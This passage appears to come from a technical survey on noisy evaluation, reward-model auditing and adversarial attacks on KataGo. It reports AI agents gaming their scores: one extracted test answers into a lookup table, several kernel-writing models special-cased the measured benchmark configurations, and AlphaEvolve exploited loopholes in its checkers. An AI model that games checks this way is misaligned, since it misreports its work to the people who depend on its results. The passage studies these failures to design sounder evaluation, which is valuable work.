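Many of the same researchers later tested that explanation with a new agent. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, changed the scoring in three ways:

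1. They split the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice, and used the same split for every candidate.
2. They hid the labels of the last two parts from the agent and calculated all scores outside its programs.
3. They kept the score for the final choice out of the search entirely.

The table shows the average percentile rank on 30 competitions, which is roughly the share of leaderboard entries that the agent beat.

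| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

These averages imply gains of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Both sets of gains are large compared with the standard errors of about 4 points. Two more days of search brought no improvement with self-reported scores.

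Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agent had overfitted to the search data. If it had, test results should have worsened as the search went on when the final program was chosen by its search score. Instead, they kept improving, and choosing by score on the untouched 10% was only marginally better. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, though they expect real overfitting could appear with more computing power.

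With a fixed split, every program gets the same examples, so a lucky split raises all their scores by similar amounts and has little effect on the ranking. If each program draws its own split, a mediocre program can rank first because of a lucky draw.

Some of the faulty scores came from bugs rather than luck. In one competition, an agent's program stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function then returned a perfect score for any predictions. A search that relies on such a score will keep the faulty program as its best candidate indefinitely. This is an extreme case of the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

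The experiment is good evidence against overfitting as the main cause, but it does not show how much of the gap came from noise and how much from gamed metrics. The paper lists agents gaming their self-reported scores as one source of the gap, and the new scoring removed both that opportunity and the random splits. Fixing the split while still letting agents report their own scores would help separate the two effects.

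Hiding labels also fails when the answers are public. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, the agent beat the best recorded result on 11. The team read the code of all its solutions and found only six of the 11 free of problems. In a task about financial documents, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. Its perfect score of 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78, would have looked like a real advance to anyone who saw only the score.

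### Why agents may overfit little

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose that this is because successful strategies are short. A strategy that can be described in a few words, such as a familiar architecture with a particular optimizer, can contain little information about individual validation examples.

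The mathematics is a counting argument. Suppose the final model depends on the validation data only through one of *M* possible messages, and the list of messages is fixed in advance. At most *M* different models can then result. For a loss between 0 and 1 and *n* validation examples, the validation result of every one of these models lies within the following margin of its true result, with probability at least 1 − δ:

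$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

To keep *M* small, Bertran and colleagues told the agent after each submission only whether the new model beat the best so far. Suppose the agent makes 50 submissions, of which seven are improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six improvements can be arranged among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence across all seven, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The margin only doubles, despite the millions of possible histories, because it depends on the logarithm of *M*.

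On all eight datasets tested, which included image classification and language modelling, Claude-based agents with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

In a second experiment, a language model compressed each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent had to rebuild the model from the prompt and the training data, without the original code or any validation feedback. In 38 of 41 cases, its result was at most 5% worse than the original. This supports the claim that the strategies are short, but the formula guarantees little here, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many 32-token prompts that the margin on 5,000 examples is about 20 points.

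The researchers also tried to make the explanation fail. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents working from 128-token prompts matched none of these 38 inflated results and fell short on 6 of the other 64. An overseer could use the same test to detect tuning to validation examples without using up held-out data.

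Results from a wider range of agents are less clear-cut. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks, using software that kept the test data from all of them. The average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, on a scale where 1 usually covers the metric's full range. The agents' average improvements were only 0.13 to 0.19, so the gap was 13% to 30% of the improvement. Part of the gap is harmless, because it ignores direction and so includes cases where the test result was better than the validation result.

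### When there are only a few test cases

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found much more failure in a different kind of search. Three language models revised kernels (small programs for graphics processors) to make them faster. In each round, the search kept the new version only if it scored higher on a few measured configurations, such as particular grid sizes. Gallego then ran the winning kernel on a configuration the search had never measured.

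The searches produced 53 winners that were at least 5% faster on the measured configurations. Sixteen of them did not keep that gain on a new configuration. Although nobody had told the models to game the test, one added a special path for the setting that all the measured configurations shared, and called it "the benchmark case" in its response. Its kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on those configurations and 0.90 times as fast on the new one.

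Gallego traced nine of the 16 failures to such special treatment of the measured configurations. Two kernels gave wrong results on the unmeasured case, and three used methods that suited only the measured data. The last two were harmless because the hardware was already at its limit, so no gain was possible.

Four more winners passed the check only because the task description had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and the models wrote a special path for that too. In a repeat with corrected descriptions, all four special paths disappeared. Including these four winners would bring the number of suspect winners to 18 of 53.

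Gallego also proves that even one bit of feedback per round lets a search inflate its score, by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/N}$ for *k* bits of feedback and *N* test cases. The proof assumes that programs can recognise individual test cases and treat them differently, as many of these kernels did.

This result is compatible with that of Bertran and colleagues. Both put the possible inflation at roughly the square root of the ratio of feedback to test cases. With three validation examples instead of 5,000, the margin for the first model in Bertran and colleagues' example would be 97 points instead of 2.4. Their guarantee also covers only new examples of the same kind, whereas Gallego deliberately chose a different kind of case for the final check. The kernel experiments do not show that one-bit feedback fails, because the models received detailed speed measurements for each configuration.

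### Loopholes in mathematical checkers

A mathematical checker can apply exact rules, but its author still has to write the right ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that look for a mathematical object, and a checker scores the best object each program finds.

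"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the checker instead of solving the problem. Some conditions, such as a function being positive, had to hold everywhere, but the checker tested them only at separate points. Other checkers relied on answers from cheap language models that were often unreliable.

Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, but the checker tests it only at evenly spaced points. The search can find a function that dips below zero between them. A finer grid makes the dips smaller but doesn't rule them out. If the function's slope is never steeper than *L* and the points are a distance *h* apart, the checker can require a value of at least *Lh*/2 at every point. The function then can't fall below zero between points.

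Georgiev and colleagues' general remedy is to design the checker more carefully. For some results, such as those on Kakeya sets (sets of points that contain a line in every direction), they also added a proof. They wanted a construction that worked for infinitely many primes *p*, so they scored each program on many large primes and averaged the results. Because this left other primes untested, they asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to derive and prove a formula for the set's size, and compared the formula with the sizes they had computed.

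In three dimensions, one construction has this size for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

For *p* = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 available points, and listing the construction's points also gives 53. This agreement raises confidence in the proof but does not establish that it is correct. In one case, the researchers also used another system, AlphaProof, to translate a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They checked the harder proofs, in four and five dimensions, by hand.

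### A procedure for choosing the winner

Rescoring a search's finalists on fresh data corrects some of the errors that the search selected for. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for reward settings that help a learning agent solve small grid puzzles. One search used CMA-ES, a method that shifts its sampling towards high scorers, and the other drew settings at random. Each search tried 120 candidates, with six training runs per candidate. Metoyer then gave the top three from each search 20 runs with new random seeds.

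| Search | Scores during the search | Scores on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

The top three candidates during the search became the bottom three. The optimizer's curse predicts their fall but does not explain why the random finalists rose. The two groups ran on different fresh seeds, so part of the reversal may have come from one group getting easier seeds. Finalists should therefore be tested on the same fresh data. Even then, their order may change on a different task. On a puzzle that neither search had used, the CMA-ES winner did better than the random-search winner.

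Testing on fresh seeds also cannot reveal a loophole that was absent from the search. When Metoyer added an action that let the agent collect reward without solving the puzzle, the CMA-ES winner's average score on one task dropped from 0.829 to 0.136.

Together, these cases support the following procedure:

1. Before the search, divide the data into four fixed parts, for training, search, selection and a final test.
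2. Calculate the scores outside the agent's reach, and return no more detail than the search needs. Often it is enough to tell the agent whether it has improved.
3. When the search ends, take the best ten or so candidates by search score. Rescore them all on the selection data with the same fresh seeds, and choose the winner by the new score.
4. Score the winner once on the final test data and report only that result.
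5. Read the winner's code for downloaded answers and special treatment of particular inputs. Then run it on a kind of case that neither the search data nor the instructions revealed.

The counting formula also shows how much selection data the third step needs. With ten finalists, *M* is 10, so at 95% confidence the margin is 2.4 points with 5,000 examples and 7.7 points with 500. A small selection set cannot separate finalists with close scores. When data is scarce, fixed splits and external scoring should come first, since Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that a separate selection set added little once those were in place.

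## Auditing the evaluator on its own

When a score comes from a learned evaluator instead of a checker program, an auditor can test the evaluator before any search uses it. The auditor picks a fixed set of questions and answers (the audit distribution), scores them with the evaluator and compares the scores with a reference judge's verdicts. This takes little compute when the evaluator is small. It makes sense to measure accuracy first, then score many artificial replies to look for strange preferences, and then edit real answers to find what causes them.

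### Accuracy on a benchmark

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), focus (staying on the question) and ties (questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow). In every domain except ties, the evaluator scores one right and three wrong answers to each prompt and earns credit if the right one scores highest, so random scoring would earn 25%. About 70% of the prompts are questions people had asked a chatbot and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, so evaluators are less likely to have trained on them. The best evaluator in the published results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

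To check whether these scores predict performance in a search, the researchers used 113 evaluators to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter generator, on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was a strong 0.87, but the evaluators ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The figure is therefore less useful for choosing between two good evaluators. Sixteen candidates are also too few to show what happens in a much larger search.

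The correlation may be lower in specialised fields. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 rankings and best-of-*n* results in that field. Its own, more specialised test reached 0.70, but the reported significance levels imply that only about nine evaluators were tested, too few to establish that the specialised test is better.

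RewardBench 2 scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 evaluators as the reward in reinforcement learning, starting each run from the same Tulu generator, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Evaluators with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly 60. Results dropped sharply when the evaluator came from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and some of the benchmark's top scorers gave no improvement. The mismatch mattered even though both lines descend from the same Llama base model. The researchers did not train with evaluators from more distant families, whose different tokenizers complicate the procedure. The benchmark still predicted best-of-*n* results well.

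Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in an earlier experiment, reported in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of one generator, each on data labeled by a different evaluator, then collected 12,190 blind votes from people comparing the models' outputs. Four of the nine copies ranked slightly below the untrained generator, including the one whose evaluator had 340 billion parameters. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. An evaluator's accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better, especially its accuracy in its weakest categories, where the correlation reached 0.80. That number is imprecise because there were only nine evaluators, but the pattern is plausible, since training can exploit any category in which the evaluator is weak.

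Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain part of the gap between accuracy and training results. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, training pushes the generator towards an answer *y* with strength

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator gives the answer, $r(y)$ is its score and *V* is the generator's average score. Suppose a generator gives a mediocre answer (quality 0.5) 60% of the time, an excellent one (quality 1) 1% of the time and worthless ones otherwise. With perfectly accurate scores, *V* is 0.31. The push towards the mediocre answer is 0.114 and the push towards the excellent one is 0.007, so training can stall around the mediocre answer for a long time. If the evaluator wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0, the push towards it becomes slightly negative, and the excellent answer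 gains ground. The error speeds up learning.

In best-of-*n*, the same error can only do harm. When the excellent answer is missing from the sample, an accurate evaluator returns the mediocre one, but the faulty evaluator may return a worthless one because it cannot distinguish the two. An accuracy benchmark counts the error the same way in both uses. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm to training. These usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still weakly.

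When a model judge writes out its reasoning, an auditor can check that reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of such judges' verdicts predicted training results poorly. A score that also included the quality of their reasoning predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark.

### Choosing among answers to one question

Many developers validate a judge with a single number, the correlation between its scores and reference labels across a whole dataset. That number can be high even if the judge is useless for best-of-*n*. In this invented example, three questions have two answers each:

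| Question | Answer | Target quality | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium | A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Medium | B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hard | A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all six answers is 0.92 because the evaluator scores answers to the easy question high and answers to the hard one low. But between two answers to the same question, it always picks the worse one. Subtracting each question's average from both columns removes the effect of difficulty. The correlation between the remaining values, called the within-prompt correlation, is −1.

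Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. The global correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. To measure the practical effect, Landesberg calculated:

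$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

The published figures also show how little of the global correlation came from comparing answers to the same prompt. Let $B_S$ and $B_Q$ be the shares of the variance in scores and in quality that come from differences between prompts. Then:

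$$r_{\text{global}} = \sqrt{B_S B_Q}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_Q)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $B_S$ was 0.74 and $B_Q$ was 0.81, so the second term was about 0.06. Even if the judge could not rank answers to the same prompt at all, its global correlation would still have been about 0.41.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time, so the choice between them was random. Scores from other judges also cluster. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used language models to grade solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10, and two Qwen models gave scores mostly near 10.

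Asking the judge to compare two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which inflated recovery, and Landesberg found less consistent gains in stricter tests with four answers. The recovery figures also depend on the reference labels. If those labels are noisy, chance partly determines which answer is labeled best, and even a perfect judge would fall short of 100%.

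RewardBench 2 avoids the main fault of global correlation because it always compares answers to the same prompt. But its answers come from 20 models and some human writers. A best-of-*n* search compares answers from one generator, which probably resemble each other more. The auditor should therefore also measure recovery, within-prompt correlation and the share of ties on answers from the generator the system will use.

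### Scoring every one-word reply

Benchmarks can reveal an evaluator's errors only on the examples they contain. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead tested every possible one-token reply to a question, where a token is a word or piece of a word. They had ten leading reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score each token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That took about 128,000 scores for each model built from Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built from Gemma 2, Google's open model.

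A complete search like this is possible only for very short replies. At an assumed 10,000 replies per second, an evaluator could score all 128,000 single tokens in 13 seconds. Scoring every pair would take 19 days, and every sequence of three more than 6,000 years.

The ten models ranked tokens differently, even when they came from the same developer. Of two such models, one put variations of "love" at the top and the other put "freedom" first. At the bottom, one had mostly violent words and slurs, and the other had mostly fragments of computer code. But the second model also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, and the first had "blacks" among its 22 lowest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety training data, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

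The researchers compared the rankings with votes from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of more than 7,000 items among the human voters and 6,591st on average among the reward models. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models were not given, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

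The researchers found two other biases:

- **Question wording.** Replies that scored badly as the "best thing ever" did not necessarily score well as the "worst thing ever". Many scored badly as both, and some, such as "depends", scored well as both. For questions about the best thing, most of the models also distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones.
- **Word frequency.** Common words tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", but in only five for "greatest" and two for "best". Part of the apparent preference for common words on the positive questions was therefore a preference for positive ones.

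An auditor should treat these results as leads to follow up. A search over full answers rarely compares single words, and a low score for a group's name on its own does not prove that the evaluator marks down a good answer for mentioning the group. Showing that requires a test on full answers, such as changing only the group's name and comparing the scores.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

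Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" came from the original language model. They scored words from two established psychological word lists as replies to 54 versions of the question. One list covers agency (achievement and individual goals, as in "success") and communion (relationships with others, as in "friends"). On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher, with a medium-sized difference. The ten top-scoring replies contained on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words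 and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

The same pattern appeared in the language models themselves, even before any training to follow instructions. The researchers also compared the two families directly with a score that needs no reward model:

$$\log \pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to question *x*. Up to scale, the expression is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through reinforcement learning. The researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities to keep tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the list. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

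These comparisons do not rule out differences in how developers trained the reward models, so the researchers trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs were needed to remove most of it.

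Large amounts of data do not always solve the problem. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text. The experiments also cannot show which family is closer to what people want, because they compared the reward models only with each other and had no correct balance of agency and communion to use as a reference.

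An auditor should ask which base model an evaluator came from and include that model in the audit. Two evaluators with the same base model may share its preferences, which would limit what a developer gains by averaging them.

### Editing one feature at a time

To find out what causes a high score, an auditor can change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same and score it again. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use such edits to test explanations of an evaluator's scores:

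1. A language model reads a question with two answers and proposes a feature that may explain why one scored higher, such as breaking a process into ordered steps.
2. A second language model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer. If the explanation is right, the score should rise.
3. It then removes the feature from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall.

The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests. The table gives results for one of the three evaluators they studied, using a 4-billion-parameter explainer.

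| Source of the explanation | Passed both tests | Predicted which answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of features | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer before this training | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Explainer after this training | 48.4% | 91.6% |

If the edits moved the scores up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests. The trained explainer did clearly better, but more than half of its explanations still failed at least one. It also predicted the higher-scoring answer far more often than it passed both tests. An explanation can reliably predict which answer the evaluator will prefer without identifying the feature that causes the preference. Auditors who accept explanations because they sound plausible or predict well will often be wrong about the cause.

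The edits are imperfect too. A language model told to make an answer more confident may also make it shorter or smoother. Earlier work by Reber and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, reduces this problem by rewriting each answer a second time, so that both versions compared contain side effects of rewriting.

In 50 pairs of answers scored by one 7-billion-parameter evaluator, He and colleagues identified six features that appeared to raise scores regardless of substance: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, straying into related topics, assertive wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Assertive wording can be as slight as writing "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". A best-of-100 search is likely to include some answers with each of these features, so even a small preference for them could determine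 which of several similarly good answers is selected.

### Looking inside the evaluator

Researchers have also begun to study the internal activations of reward models. He et al. mention work that uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as a connection to safety. Because an evaluator outputs a single number, an auditor can switch off one feature at a time and measure how much the score changes.

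For now, an auditor of a small evaluator can reasonably expect a partial list of what moves the score, but not proof that the list is complete. Each test takes less compute on a small evaluator, but the number of tests still grows quickly when features are tested in combination. With 10,000 features, switching off each one takes 10,000 runs per answer, and testing every pair takes about 50 million. Some small evaluators also depend on a large model. The 2-million-parameter one described earlier reads the activations of an 8-billion-parameter generator. Researchers traced the small Sokoban network's planning in detail but did not explain all of its behaviour.

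### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a repair

Developers usually try to remove a bias once an audit has found it. He and colleagues retrained their evaluators on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the superficial features added. For the evaluator in the table, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain may have come from the extra training alone.

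Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score on a fixed audit distribution can establish that such a repair worked. A repair that targets one feature, such as length, can have several outcomes once a search or a training run optimizes the new score:

- The bias disappears and target quality rises.
- Target quality rises, but another bias changes too.
- The pressure moves to another bias, and target quality stays the same or falls. The researchers call this reward bias substitution.
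- The repair overcorrects, so that target quality falls without any shift to another bias.

The proof constructs four cases that have the same audit examples, evaluator, repair and target quality, and differ only in the generator. Every score computed from the audit examples is therefore the same in all four cases, yet each case has a different outcome. This holds even if the auditor knows the exact target quality of every audit example.

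A simplified version shows why the generator matters. Suppose the evaluator's score is a weighted sum of features that follow a normal distribution in the generator's answers. If a repair removes a weight *w* on length, then after optimization the average of any other feature *j* changes by

$$-\frac{w}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(j, \text{length})$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original generator. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if longer answers from this generator tend to have more of feature *j* and negative if they tend to have less. In the table, *w*/β is 1, target quality depends only on thoroughness, and confidence is another feature that the evaluator wrongly rewards.

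| Generator | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with thoroughness | Change in confidence | Change in target quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | bias removed |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | better, but more confident |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | bias moved |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrected |

Generator C's longer answers are more thorough and less confident, so its answers become less thorough and more confident once length no longer earns a reward. None of these covariances can be measured from a fixed set of answers from other models.

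The theorem shows that identical audit results can hide different outcomes, but not that they usually do, so it is compatible with the strong correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results. A benchmark can help people choose among many evaluators even if it can't certify a particular repair. The proof also assumes that the audit distribution stays the same when the generator changes. An audit on the generator's own answers would detect the differences in the table, although it might include few of the extreme answers that a large search selects.

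Lamparth and colleagues also produced a shift of this kind in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the evaluator that had scored highest in the published RewardBench 2 results. They subtracted a length penalty of λ per 100 tokens from each score and ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
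|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and its answers much less accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the repair had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the change. It is less clear that pressure moved from length to confidence. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact or express doubt, which could lower accuracy without any pressure towards confidence.

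Other features can be linked to length too. In 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. Penalising length could therefore encourage flattery, although flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

The researchers then tested two published methods for removing length bias, using five reward models in best-of-*n*. One method subtracts from each answer's score the typical score for answers of that length. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 (ignoring sign). But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics fell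 by 3.6 points. A length correction therefore needs the same within-prompt check as the evaluator.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. Five had at least one setting in which target quality fell, two of them in the researchers' own retests. Another 12 measured an improvement in the optimized model's answers but did not check whether other biases had changed. The other 13 did not measure the effect on the optimized model's quality. The published results cannot rule out that all 30 repairs failed, but they do not show that they did.

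A second theorem shows that it would be enough to measure target quality and the other suspected biases in the answers produced by optimizing the original score and in those produced by optimizing the repaired one. The researchers recommend running the repaired evaluator in best-of-*n* or a short training run with at least two generators of different origins, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even then, the result covers only the biases on the auditor's list, and the pressure may have moved to a bias that nobody measured.

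## Auditing the evaluator with a search turned against it

A fixed set of examples cannot certify an evaluator, because the errors that matter depend on which candidates a search will select. An audit can get closer to those errors by running its own search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible 200-token answers, and a benchmark contains a few thousand of them. An auditor's search doesn't examine many more, but it uses the evaluator's scores to move towards answers that score too high.

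The best-documented audit of this kind tested KataGo, the open-source Go program. Go players had used it for practice and analysis since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaws that the audit found.

### A flaw that a little search corrects

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second Go network, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

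The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much compute. Yet a novice on the research team beat the adversary easily. Against KataGo, it secured one corner and left a few stray stones elsewhere. KataGo then passed, as if the rest of the board were safely its own, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory, so KataGo lost.

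A small amount of search stopped this attack. When KataGo examined eight positions before each move (8 visits), the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3%. That adversary planned its moves as if KataGo did not search. When it simulated KataGo's search, it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and at 32 or more it could no longer exploit the flaw.

The policy output chose the fatal pass, but the value output was also wrong. KataGo won only 1.2% of 250 games, yet after its last move in each game, the value output put its chance of winning above 99.5%. It also predicted that KataGo would win by 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

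Search probably corrected the mistake because the end of the game was only two moves away, which even a short search can reach. Once both players pass, the game is over, and the program can count the score by the rules instead of estimating it with the network.

### A flaw that survives ten million visits

The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version. They trained a new adversary against it, this time gradually increasing KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. The new adversary found a different flaw.

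In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large group that formed a closed ring, then surrounded and captured it. A strong Go player on the team thought that even someone with a few months' experience might have saved the stones.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
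| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the no-passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule made little difference, since the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits without it. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any human at somewhat more than 128 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the overall decline is too large for that. More search helps, but far too slowly to be a practical defence.

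KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The two flaws are not perfectly comparable, because the passing adversary trained only against KataGo without search. A passing adversary trained against KataGo with search might have won more often at 32 visits.

### Why search corrects some errors and carries others forward

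To see how search affects the ring flaw, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. These games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits.

The errors that the fully trained adversary exploited were harder to correct. The researchers took five positions from games it won against KataGo playing with a million visits, and KataGo failed to find a winning move in any of them even with a billion visits.

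One reason is that the later adversary set its traps further ahead. In 25 of the earlier adversary's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The average was 8.4 moves in 25 of the later adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits. If a search has to consider five plausible moves at each turn, it must examine 25 times as many positions to look two moves further.

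Nearly all the positions the search averages over before the capture contain the same ring, and the network misjudges them in the same way. Averaging does not remove this common-mode error. The average starts to improve only when the search reaches positions near or after the capture, where the network recognises the loss. With the passing flaw, the search reaches a correct result after two moves.

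This is fairly strong evidence that the value estimate is at fault. Suppose the policy gives the saving move a prior of only 0.1%. If the search had still not tried that move after ten million walks, the exploration term in the selection rule given earlier would be about 3.5, which is more than any possible difference in value, so the search is certain to try it. But if the saving move and the losing move both appear to win 99% of the time, the search cannot distinguish them by value and divides its walks roughly in proportion to the priors, so the policy's priors can determine the move because of an error in the value output.

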